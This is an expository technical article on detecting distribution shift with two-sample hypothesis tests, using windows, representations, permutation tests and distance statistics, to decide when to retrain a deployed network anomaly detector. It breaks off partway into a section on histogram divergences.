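# Using hypothesis tests for distribution shift to decide when to update a deployed anomaly detector

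## Why a deployed anomaly detector goes out of date

An anomaly detector is a model that gives each item an anomaly score, which is higher the further the item departs from normal data, and flags items whose score passes a threshold. Banks use such detectors on card payments, and network operators use them on traffic. The model learns what normal data look like from a past sample. Normal data keep changing after that but the model does not, so a detector that worked well at release can end up flagging ordinary items and missing bad ones. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. Retraining takes resources each time, so operators want evidence that the data have changed before they do it. A statistical hypothesis test on the incoming data can provide that evidence.

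### A detector for network connections

A detector monitoring a university network might receive a short record of each connection: how long it lasted, which service it used (web, mail, or DNS, the lookup that turns a site's name into a numerical address), how many bytes went each way, and a flag for how it ended. These are among the 14 features in Kyoto-2006+, a dataset of ten years of records from Kyoto University. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) uses this dataset to test how well detectors keep working over time.

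One common way to score such a record uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The network is trained to rebuild normal connections accurately. It rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of connection poorly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. Other designs estimate probabilities directly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point $x$ where the probability density of normal data, $p^+(x)$, is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The score can then be $-\log p^+(x)$, which is high where normal data are rare.

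Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of normal connections score above it. A network with a million normal connections a day then produces 10,000 false positives (normal items that the detector flags) daily. Raising the threshold reduces that number, but the detector misses more attacks because more of them score below it. The 1% rate holds only while normal connections keep the distribution they had when the operator chose the threshold. If that distribution shifts so that 3% score above the threshold, the same model gives analysts 30,000 false positives a day.

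Many detectors, the autoencoder included, train on normal data alone, which Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), call "zero-positive" learning. A classifier trains on labelled examples of both classes, normal connections and attacks, and learns a boundary between them. Labelled attacks are scarce, and Ruff and colleagues point out that the known anomalies rarely represent all the possible ones. A normal-only detector avoids that difficulty, but everything then rests on its picture of normal. Han and colleagues describe such detectors as immune to changes in attack behaviour and more exposed to changes in normal behaviour. (Much of the published work on ageing network models concerns classifiers, and its numbers carry over to normal-only detectors only roughly.)

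### How far performance can fall

Dragoi and colleagues trained eleven detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on held-out traffic from the same years, traffic from 2011 to 2013, and traffic from 2014 and 2015. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal item, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Detector | Same years | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
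| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local outlier factor (compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours) | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Deep SVDD (a neural network that pulls normal data into a small sphere) | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |

A value below 50% means that attacks tended to look more normal than normal connections did. None of the eleven detectors scored above 50.4% in the last two years. One likely cause is a jump in DNS traffic, from 4% of connections in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Another change was that the attacks of 2014 and 2015 lay close to the normal traffic of the training years, by the researchers' distance measure. This conflicts with the description of normal-only detectors as "immune". They need no knowledge of past attacks, but they will still miss an attack that resembles old normal traffic.

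The Kyoto machines were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers, and 89.5% of the records are attacks. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a detector goes out of date on an ordinary office network.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift, which many papers call "drift", is a change in the probability distribution that produces the data. Here $x$ is a connection's record and $y$ is its correct label, normal or attack. The joint distribution factorises as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard definitions of shift differ in which factor changes.

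| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Network example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, how often each input occurs | $p(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given input | Staff begin to work from home, and remote logins, legitimate all along, go from rare to common |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, the share of each class | $p(x \mid y)$, what each class looks like | A scanning campaign raises attacks from 1 in 1,000 connections to 1 in 50, and each scan looks as scans did before |
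| Concept change | $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | The university bans a file-sharing service that it used to allow |
| Normality shift | $p(x \mid \text{normal})$, what normal data look like | Possibly the anomalies | A browser update enlarges the opening messages of encrypted connections |

With $p$ for the old distribution and $q$ for the new one, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) writes covariate shift as $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and label shift as $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the distributions that a definition leaves out. These can matter. For instance, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that $p(y \mid x)$ can change under label shift. Suppose a record is 100 times as common among attacks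 as among normal connections. The chance that it is an attack is about 9% when 1 connection in 1,000 is an attack, and about 67% when 1 in 50 is. An analyst ought to treat the same record quite differently in these two cases.

Concept change is the hardest kind to detect. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can invalidate a model's decision boundary without changing the distribution of the observed data. The day after the file-sharing ban, traffic may look the same as before, and comparing unlabelled records will then not reveal that the rules have changed.

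Covariate shift is easier to detect, and some researchers think it harmless. Han and colleagues set aside changes in $p(x)$ alone on the ground that they do not lower a model's performance. For a detector whose score tracks rarity, that seems wrong. Suppose remote logins make up 0.5% of normal traffic and all score above the threshold. They account for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Once they make up 10% of normal traffic, they account for 10%, though each login is as legitimate as ever. (This covariate shift is also a normality shift, since the mix of normal data has changed.)

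Normality shift is the main concern for a detector trained only on normal data. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* that it often sharply increases false positives in network traffic. It can also hide anomalies. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) found that after a change in the background or style of images, many normal images got high anomaly scores and some abnormal ones got low scores.

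A normality shift is under way on the web as browsers and servers adopt encryption keys meant to resist quantum computers. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies a hybrid scheme in which the key material sent by the client grows from 32 to 1,216 bytes and the server's from 32 to 1,120. The researchers recorded visits to 195 websites under the old and new schemes and tested classifiers that infer the website from its encrypted traffic. When trained on old traffic, ET-BERT was 93% accurate on old traffic but 63% on new, and YaTC was 100% accurate on old traffic but 36% on new. When trained on new traffic, ET-BERT reached 93% on new traffic and YaTC 99.9%. The new traffic was therefore no harder to classify, and accuracy had fallen because the old models were out of date. The study didn't test anomaly detectors, but the inputs to a detector that uses packet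 sizes would change in the same way.

A detector can be out of date on its first day, even if normal data has not changed since training, because its training sample was too small or too narrow to include all valid normal data. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, use the term "normality shift" for the data that such a sample leaves out.

Shifts also differ in speed. An abrupt shift happens from one day to the next, as when an operator replaces a firewall overnight. A gradual shift spreads over months or years while old and new patterns coexist. Li and colleagues expect the new encryption keys to cause a gradual shift. They mixed old and new traffic in six proportions, and four of their five classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the share of new traffic rose. The same data can show both kinds of shift. Dragoi and colleagues followed one detector month by month, and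 its performance on normal connections fell slowly for years, then dropped suddenly just before 2014. Some shifts also recur, such as those that follow the university calendar.

### One odd connection, or a changed batch

An anomaly detector checks whether an individual connection fits the normal pattern, for example when a laptop uploads 40 gigabytes to an unknown address at three in the morning. A change in the mix of connections is visible only across a batch. If DNS lookups used to make up 4% of connections and now make up 37% of a batch of 10,000, each lookup may still be ordinary and get a low score.

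Rabanser and colleagues note that detecting a shift from a single new item reduces to anomaly detection, and that a method that compares whole distributions cannot be used to decide whether any particular item belongs. An operator therefore needs both an anomaly detector and a shift test on the same stream. Their roles overlap somewhat, because a burst of similar attacks also changes the batch, and a shift test alone cannot distinguish that burst from a new kind of normal traffic.

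### What a hypothesis test reports

A shift test compares a test window of recent data with a reference window, an older sample that represents the data used to build the current model. The null hypothesis is that both windows come from the same distribution. The test computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

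Suppose DNS lookups have long made up 4% of connections, and a test window of 200 connections contains 15 of them where 8 would be typical. If the share is still 4% and connections are independent, a window would contain 15 or more lookups a little under 2% of the time. That is the p-value for a test that looks for a rise. Real connections come in bursts, which makes high counts more likely than this calculation assumes. As Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and doesn't give the probability of the hypothesis, so this result does not mean there is a 98% chance that the network has changed.

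The operator fixes a significance level, α, in advance and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. With α at 5%, the test in this example reports a shift at 14 lookups or more. The level caps the risk of a false alarm, in which the shift test reports a shift and none has occurred: if nothing has changed, at most 5% of such tests will do so. (A false alarm is an error of the shift test, a false positive an error of the anomaly detector.)

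Power is the probability that the test detects a shift of a given kind and size. If the DNS share has risen to 6%, a window of 200 connections contains the 14 lookups needed for an alarm less than a third of the time, so the test usually misses the shift. With 2,000 connections, at the same α, the power is about 99%. With ten million, the test would usually detect a rise from 4% to 4.02%, which hardly any operator would care about. An alarm is therefore evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure how important the change is. Wasserstein and Lazar make the general point that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

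This example tracks a single proportion. More generally, a two-sample test is any hypothesis test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Some, such as permutation tests, can compare whole records without assuming the data follow a particular distribution.

### Why not retrain all the time

An operator could retrain every night instead of testing for shift, but this would require labels and computation. Even a normal-only detector needs labels, because somebody has to confirm that the new training data are normal. The detector cannot do this itself, since it gives high scores to both attacks and legitimate connections of a new kind. Without labels, the model may learn to treat attacks as normal, a risk that Huang and colleagues call anomaly contamination. However, Zha and colleagues consider manual labelling impractical because there is so much traffic. Retraining also takes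 a lot of computation, according to *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025), and a small sensor that cannot train its own model must send data out and receive a new model over whatever link it has.

Somebody then has to check the newly trained model. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) call this model the challenger and the deployed one the incumbent, and they stress that an alarm does not establish that the challenger is better. But in their thirteen replays of real traffic in its true order, always deploying the challenger never did worse overall than never updating. They caution that thirteen replays cannot show how often harm occurs in practice. Still, on this evidence, the main argument against constant retraining is the resources it takes, and a shift test is much less useful where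 retraining takes very few.

### The update loop

Soukup and colleagues tested each new window in a year of traffic from an internet provider for distribution shift. When the test detected a shift, they replaced the oldest training data with that window and retrained the classifier. This classifier did much better than one they never retrained, which shows that retraining helped. A fixed retraining schedule might have done as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the test was a good way to decide when to retrain.

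In this loop, an alarm leads directly to a new model. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat raising an alarm, building a challenger model, and deciding whether to deploy it as separate steps. With those steps added, the loop runs as follows.

1. Collect a test window of recent data.
2. Compare it with the reference window by a two-sample test.
3. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below α.
4. Decide whether the alarm justifies an update. The shift may be harmless, or it may be an attack that the model should not learn as normal.
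5. Update, by training a challenger on data that include the new normal patterns.
6. Check the challenger against the incumbent on data that neither has trained on, and deploy whichever does better.

If the challenger replaces the deployed model, the operator also replaces the reference window with data that match the new model. Otherwise the next test would compare incoming traffic with an older state of the network that the model no longer reflects, and would probably raise the same alarm again.

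## Choosing which data to compare

Step 2 of the update loop compares a test window with a reference window. The operator first has to choose the two windows and a representation, which is what the test compares for each item, such as all its raw features or only its anomaly score. A poor choice of the windows or the representation can make a shift undetectable with any test.

### Fixed, sliding and neighbouring windows

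A fixed reference stays the same until the operator resets it, usually when a new model goes into service. A sliding reference moves forward with the stream, for example by always covering the 30 days before the test window. The shortest sliding reference is the batch immediately before the test window. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also lists growing references, which keep their starting point and add new data, and implicit references, which use a model trained on the older data in place of the data itself.

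Suppose DNS lookups have long made up 4% of connections, and their share then starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points a day. Each day the operator samples 2,000 connections and tests for a rise at α = 5%. If connections are independent, the chance of an alarm on a given day is roughly as follows.

| Day | DNS share | Reference: previous day | Reference: previous 30 days | Reference: the 30 days before the rise began |
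| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 58% | 70% |
| 20 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 99% |
| 30 | 7% | 6% | 89% | over 99% |

Comparing with the previous day is nearly useless because one day's rise is only about a sixth of the typical random difference between two such samples. Over the 60 days in which the share climbs from 4% to 10%, this comparison would produce about four alarms, compared with three if nothing had changed. The 30-day reference does better because its average lags about two weeks behind the present. But if the share rose ten times more slowly, the 30-day comparison would have only about a 10% chance of an alarm on any day, while the chance with the fixed reference would still reach 99% after 200 days.

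Comparing neighbouring batches also works poorly for some abrupt shifts. If the share jumps from 4% to 5% overnight and stays there, comparing the first day with the day before has a 45% chance of raising an alarm. If it raises no alarm, every later comparison has 5% on both sides, so the chance of an alarm drops back to α. Comparing with the fixed reference has a 70% chance of raising an alarm each day, so an alarm within three days is about 97% likely.

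In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare only neighbouring batches, which they describe as a simplification. In their system, OCLADS, a small device sends images to a nearby server, which runs the test. In one experiment, the test detected 39 of 54 abrupt shifts. The other 15 each lasted at least five batches, but after the first batch, both of the batches being compared came from the new distribution, so only a false alarm or a further shift could trigger an update.

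The drawback of a fixed reference is that slow, expected changes accumulate. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a study of attack detection in quantum key distribution (a way of exchanging encryption keys by light signals), compares the equipment with its state at commissioning. Harmless ageing gradually widens the range of normal readings, so the alarm threshold has to rise and the test's power falls. The proposed system therefore also compares the most recent $M$ windows with a sliding reference, the $R$ windows just before them. A shorter sliding reference makes this comparison noisier. The noise variance grows by a factor of about $1 + M/R$, which is an increase of a third for $M = 16$ and $R = 48$ and a doubling when $M = R$. An attack that builds up over a period longer than the sliding reference can still go undetected by this comparison, so *Q-TRACE* keeps the fixed reference as well.

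That seems a sensible default for anomaly detectors too. The fixed reference represents the data the model was built for, so comparing new data with it helps to judge whether the model is out of date. Comparing new data with a sliding reference shows recent changes, which helps to date a shift and find its cause.

The length of the test window also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: small windows suit sudden shifts but may not capture gradual ones, while large windows are more accurate but may miss rapid changes. Very small windows can also cause false alarms. In simulated 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the population stability index, a popular measure that compares the share of data in each of a set of bins, often gave false alarms when windows held fewer than about 200 items.

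### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose web browsing makes up 70% of a university's connections on weekdays and 40% at weekends, and nothing else changes. With 2,000 connections a day, a comparison with the previous day will raise an alarm almost every Saturday and Monday. A fixed reference taken from weekdays will raise one on both days of every weekend. A reference covering a whole week will also raise alarms if the test window is a single day, because the weekly average is 61% and an ordinary Tuesday is at 70%.

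In each of these cases, the two windows do come from different distributions, so the detection is not strictly a false alarm, but it is still no reason to update the model. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) notes that operators often respond by making the test less sensitive, which also makes it miss shifts that matter. It proposes a test that lets the operator name the conditions that may vary, such as the time of day, and detects only changes that those conditions do not explain.

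A simpler remedy is to compare matching windows, such as a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays or one whole week with another. Using whole weeks delays the alarm and can average out a shift. If backups move from night to working hours, the weekly mix of connections stays the same, and the test will miss the change unless time of day is one of its features. Hinder and colleagues warn that a badly chosen split can hide a shift in this way, but they also cite theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice.

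### Features, outputs or scores

Testing the raw features discards no information, so it can in principle detect any change in the inputs. But power tends to fall as the number of features grows, and a single unsuitable feature can make the test useless. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected artificial shifts into a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer. A test of each column separately raised an alarm at every position, with or without an injected shift. They traced this to columns resembling identifiers, whose values differed between the sampled stretches of the table. Connection numbers and timestamps would cause the same problem in network data.

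Examining features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. If long connections used to be mostly uploads and are now mostly downloads, the distributions of duration and direction may each stay the same. Pullu and colleagues ran their tests on five families of artificial streams in which the features kept their distribution but their relation to the class label changed. The column-by-column test missed the shift in two of the families, even with the label included as a column, while the tests that combined columns detected it in all five.

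One compromise is to compare reduced features. Principal components analysis keeps the combinations of features that vary most, a random projection mixes features with random weights, and an autoencoder's compressed representation can also be used. Reducing the features matters more for an image with thousands of pixels than for a connection record with 14 features.

The operator can also test the model's output, either a classifier's probability for each class or a detector's anomaly scores. Anomaly scores are convenient because the detector already computes them and there is only one per item. They also tend to rise when normal data change. Han and colleagues also test anomaly scores, after calibrating them. The reference scores must come from data that the model did not train on. An autoencoder reconstructs the connections it trained on better than new ones, so comparing new scores with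 training scores could indicate a shift on the first day even if the data had not changed.

### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave a theoretical reason to test a model's outputs. Their method, black-box shift detection, needs no access to the model's internals. In their example, a pneumonia classifier labels 0.1% of X-rays positive in the months after its release and 5% the next January. Because the classifier is the same, the distribution of X-rays must have changed.

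The mathematics is simplest under label shift, where each class looks as it did before and only the shares change. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's output and $y$ for the correct label. Then the new distribution of outputs is

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y).$$

Suppose a network detector flags 80% of attacks and 1% of normal connections. If attacks rise from 1 in 1,000 connections to 1 in 50, the share of all traffic it flags rises from 1.08% to 2.58%. An operator who knows the detector's two rates can calculate the new share of attacks from that 2.58%, without new labels. This fails only if the detector flags attacks and normal connections at the same rate, because its output then carries no information about the class. With any number of classes, the calculation requires the confusion matrix (the table of how often each output occurs with each correct label) to be invertible.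 Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, if the matrix is invertible and the new data contain no new class, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the class shares do. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the test's power rose as they trained the classifier for longer.

Outside label shift, a change in the outputs still implies a change in the inputs, but the inputs can change while the outputs do not. Suppose web connections make up 60% of normal traffic and mail connections 30%, and both kinds have the same distribution of anomaly scores. The university then moves its mail to a website, and the shares become 85% and 5%. A test on the type of service would detect this with 100 connections. A test on the scores would raise an alarm with probability α, however many connections it used, because the distribution of scores has not changed.

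Such a shift can do harm even though the detector flags no more connections than before. The old model still treats mail connections as ordinary when they have become rare, so an attacker who uses the mail service will get a low score. Stable scores guarantee a stable number of flags, but the number of attacks among the flagged items can still change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct for any reduced representation, but guess that they are very unlikely unless somebody is trying to evade the test. That assumption is less safe in network security than in image classification.

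### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of representations. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and artificially shifted only the test images. The shifts included random noise, rotation and zoom, removal of images from one class, adversarial changes (small alterations computed to fool the classifier), and some combinations. Most came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, tested for a shift at α = 5%, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

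The table gives the share of shifts detected. Every row but the last comes from testing each dimension separately and correcting for the number of tests.

| Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
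| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The output probabilities did best at every sample size, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts and the theory did not cover them. The predicted class alone had the lowest, or joint lowest, figure in every column. By analogy, an operator should probably test the full distribution of anomaly scores, not just the number of flags.

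The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between shifts. With 100 images, the test on output probabilities detected 70% of the strong rotations and zooms but only 7% of the class removals. It detected the weakest noise 10% of the time even with 10,000 images. With 100 images, the detection rate was 25% when a shift affected a tenth of the images and 64% when it affected all of them.

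Pullu and colleagues reproduced the results for raw pixels, random projections, and a joint test on raw pixels, with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. They did not repeat the test on output probabilities, which produced the most interesting result. That test also doesn't transfer directly to a detector trained only on normal data, because such a detector has no class probabilities to test.

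### Later work on windows

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to compare test windows of 10 to 1,000 images with a fixed reference of 49,000. It measured how well each method separated shifted from unshifted windows by ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance. With one standard network and windows of 50 images, separate tests on the output probabilities scored 87%, and the same tests on the network's last internal representation scored 81%. With windows of 1,000, the scores were 100% and 86%. But with windows of 10, the internal representation did better, scoring 72% against 61% for the output probabilities.

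The paper's own method reached 95% with windows of 50. It sets ten thresholds on the classifier's confidence, uses the reference to calculate a lower bound on the share of images that should exceed each threshold, and raises an alarm when the shares in a window fall significantly below those bounds. Since it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds, a check took under a millisecond, while the tests on output probabilities took 95 seconds with a simulated reference of a million images. The method misses shifts that make the model more confident, because it only sets lower bounds. The equivalent for an anomaly detector would be a shift that lowers the scores.

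*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the case of anomaly scores. It gave every image a score for how unfamiliar it looked to a classifier, then compared the scores in a test window with those of 1,000 reference images. The choice of score mattered a great deal. For windows of just three images, all paintings, cartoons and the like rather than photographs, the 14 individual scores ranged from 50% to 92% on the same measure, and a combination of all 14 reached 94%. In a separate experiment, image quality gradually worsened, and the average combined score over a sliding window of 64 images followed the classifier's accuracy closely, with a mean correlation of 0.96 in magnitude. These are large changes to images, and a modest change in network traffic would surely need bigger windows.

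In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) tested the outputs of a network's hidden layers, which are the intermediate values it computes before making a prediction. For each unit in three networks trained on MNIST, they split the outputs into random subsets of 500 and compared each subset with the outputs for validation images, using a chi-squared test on binned counts at α = 1%. A unit passed if more than half of its tests found no significant difference. When they swapped black and white in the images, accuracy fell from about 90% to between 5% and 11%, and fewer than 1% of units passed.

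However, only 60% to 77% of units passed on ordinary test images, when nearly all should have. One likely reason is that the calculation treats the reference counts as exact, though they too come from samples of 500. Another may be that MNIST's official training and test images differ slightly. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes slant differently. The pass rate fell along with accuracy as the researchers added noise, so it may still be useful as a relative measure. An operator would have to learn its usual level first and could not rely on the nominal 1%.

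### When only high-scoring items reach the test

Some devices cannot afford to send all their data to the server that runs the test. In OCLADS the device gives priority to the items with the highest anomaly scores, because these are the most useful for training. Marinova and colleagues point out that the server is then testing the distribution left after this selection. If the device sends every item $x$ whose score $s(x)$ is at least $t$, the items that arrive have density

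$$p_{\text{sent}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(s \ge t)} \quad \text{where } s(x) \ge t,$$

and zero elsewhere. Any shift confined to low-scoring items, such as the move from mail to web, is therefore undetectable at the server.

Dividing by $P(s \ge t)$ also hides changes in the share of traffic that scores at or above $t$. Suppose the device sends 10 connections from one batch of 1,000 and 30 from the next, with the same mix of connections each time. The share of high-scoring traffic has tripled, which could mean three times as many false positives. A two-sample test on the items received can't detect this increase, because both sets come from the same distribution. The server should therefore track the number of items sent as well as their content.

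Comparing only the items that score above the threshold can also make a shift easier to detect. Suppose remote logins rise from 0.5% to 1% of traffic and all of them score above the threshold, along with another 0.5% of traffic that stays constant. Remote logins then rise from 50% to 67% of the items above the threshold. A test comparing 150 of these items from before the change with 150 from after would usually detect the difference. Random samples of 150 from all traffic would contain about one remote login each, too few to detect the change reliably.

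The selection also depends on the model, so it changes whenever the device receives an update. The first comparison after an update may then be between items selected by the old model and items selected by the new one, and the test could detect a shift when the traffic has not changed. This doesn't seem to have caused much trouble in OCLADS: the server raised 35 false alarms in the 701 batches without a shift, which is the 5% expected at its significance level. Marinova and colleagues worry more about missed shifts. If the server misses one, the outdated model continues to select which items to send, and a poor selection can weaken both later tests and later training. Sending a small random sample from every batch and testing it separately would avoid the dependence on the model, but would require some extra transmission.

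## How a two-sample test reaches a verdict

After the operator chooses the windows and the representation, a two-sample test computes a test statistic, a number that is larger the more the two windows differ. Two random samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution, so the operator also needs to know how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed. A formula gives this for a few statistics, while a permutation test works it out from the data and can use any statistic.

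### A permutation test by hand

Suppose the reference window contains four anomaly scores, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the test window contains 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. If the statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, its value is 0.30.

If the distribution has not changed, it is pure chance which four of the eight scores came first, and any other division into two groups of four was equally likely. The test compares the real division with others:

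1. Compute the statistic $T$ on the real windows.
2. Pool the items from both windows and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic on these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $I$ permuted statistics, $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(I)}$.
5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{1 + I}.$$

With only eight scores, the operator can skip the random dealing and go through all 70 possible divisions. Four of them are:

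| First group | Second group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 (the real windows) | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.30 |

Of the 69 divisions other than the real one, only the mirror image in the last row reaches 0.30. The p-value is therefore (1 + 1)/(1 + 69) = 2/70, or 0.029, and at α = 5% the test raises an alarm. But a change in one score could have prevented the alarm. If the lowest new score had been 0.22 instead of 0.40, four of the 70 divisions would have been at least as extreme as the real one, and the p-value would have been 0.057.

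With three scores in each window, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores between the windows, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore can't detect any shift at α = 5%, even if the new scores are a thousand times the old ones. A one-sided test for a rise doesn't count the mirror image, so its p-value can just reach 0.05. With five scores in each window, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008.

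### Drawing permutations at random

Two windows of 100 items have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible divisions, so in practice the test samples a few hundred or thousand of them. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the formula counts the real division as one of the possibilities. Many programs leave it out and report the plain share of permuted statistics that reach the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this raises the false-alarm rate. With $m$ random permutations the rate becomes

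$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m + 1},$$

which at α = 5% is 9.5% for 20 permutations and 5.9% for 100. The error is relatively much worse at strict significance levels. An operator who sets α = 0.1% and draws 100 permutations would get false alarms 1% of the time, ten times the intended rate, because the plain share is sometimes exactly zero.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the 1 included is exact if every draw is a different division and none repeats the real one. Most software allows repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too high, but this matters only when the windows are tiny. In an example from Phipson and Smyth with five items in each group, none of 100 permutations produces a statistic as large as the observed one. The formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, and the exact value is 0.0080.

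Using few permutations doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it lowers the power and makes the result depend on which permutations are drawn. If a p-value would be 0.05 with unlimited permutations, its standard error is about 0.022 with 99 permutations and 0.007 with 999. The test could then raise an alarm on one run and not on the next, even with the same two windows.

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the items are independent, and network connections are not. Suppose connections arrive in groups of five, with each group using a single service. The variance of the share of DNS lookups between windows is then five times what it would be if connections were independent, and a test at α = 5% gives false alarms about 38% of the time. Shuffling whole groups instead of single connections fixes this if the groups are independent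 of each other, though the test then has a fifth as many units.

### Distances between cumulative distributions

The permutation procedure leaves the choice of statistic open, and the power depends heavily on that choice. For one number per item, such as an anomaly score, two common statistics use the cumulative distribution $F(x)$, the share of a window's scores that are at or below $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

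$$D = \sup_x \lvert F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \rvert.$$

In the example with four scores in each window $D$ is 1, because at 0.30 the old curve has reached 100% and the new one is still at zero. Computing $D$ only requires sorting the scores, and it needs no permutations when the windows are large. With $n$ old and $m$ new scores, the test raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds

$$\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha/2)\,\frac{n+m}{2nm}}.$$

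At α = 5% that is a gap of 6.1 percentage points for two windows of 1,000.

This statistic is weak in the tails, which matter most to an anomaly detector. Suppose the share of normal connections that score above the detector's threshold rises from 1% to 3%, and the other scores keep their relative frequencies. False positives triple, but the two curves are never more than 2 percentage points apart. With 1,000 scores in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would rarely detect the change, while directly comparing the shares above the threshold would detect it about 89% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 9,200 scores in each window for a 2-point gap to reach its alarm level.

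The squared distance between cumulative distributions adds up the gaps over the whole range:

$$T = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lvert F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \rvert^2 \, dx.$$

For the eight scores, the squared distance $T$ is 0.24. If the new scores had been 0.60 to 0.75 instead, $T$ would have been 0.44, while $D$ would still have been 1, so $T$ reflects how far scores move as well as how many move. Computing $T$ also requires only a sort, though each permutation repeats the calculation on the shuffled scores.

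Because the integral runs along the score scale, however, a few huge scores can dominate it. Suppose each window has 100 scores, with 99 below about 1 and one around 1,000. Just under half of the random divisions put both huge scores in the same group, which adds about 0.4 to $T$. Raising all the ordinary scores in one window by 0.1 adds only about 0.01. The p-value would therefore be near one half, and the test would miss the shift. Reconstruction errors often have long tails like this, so it seems wise to take logarithms of the scores first. The classical Cramér–von Mises test, which uses a similar statistic, avoids the problem by weighting each gap by the number of scores nearby instead of by distance.

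### Divergence between histograms

Another approach sorts each window into bins and compares the shares. With $p_i$ for the share of old items in bin $i$ and $q_i$ for the share of new ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

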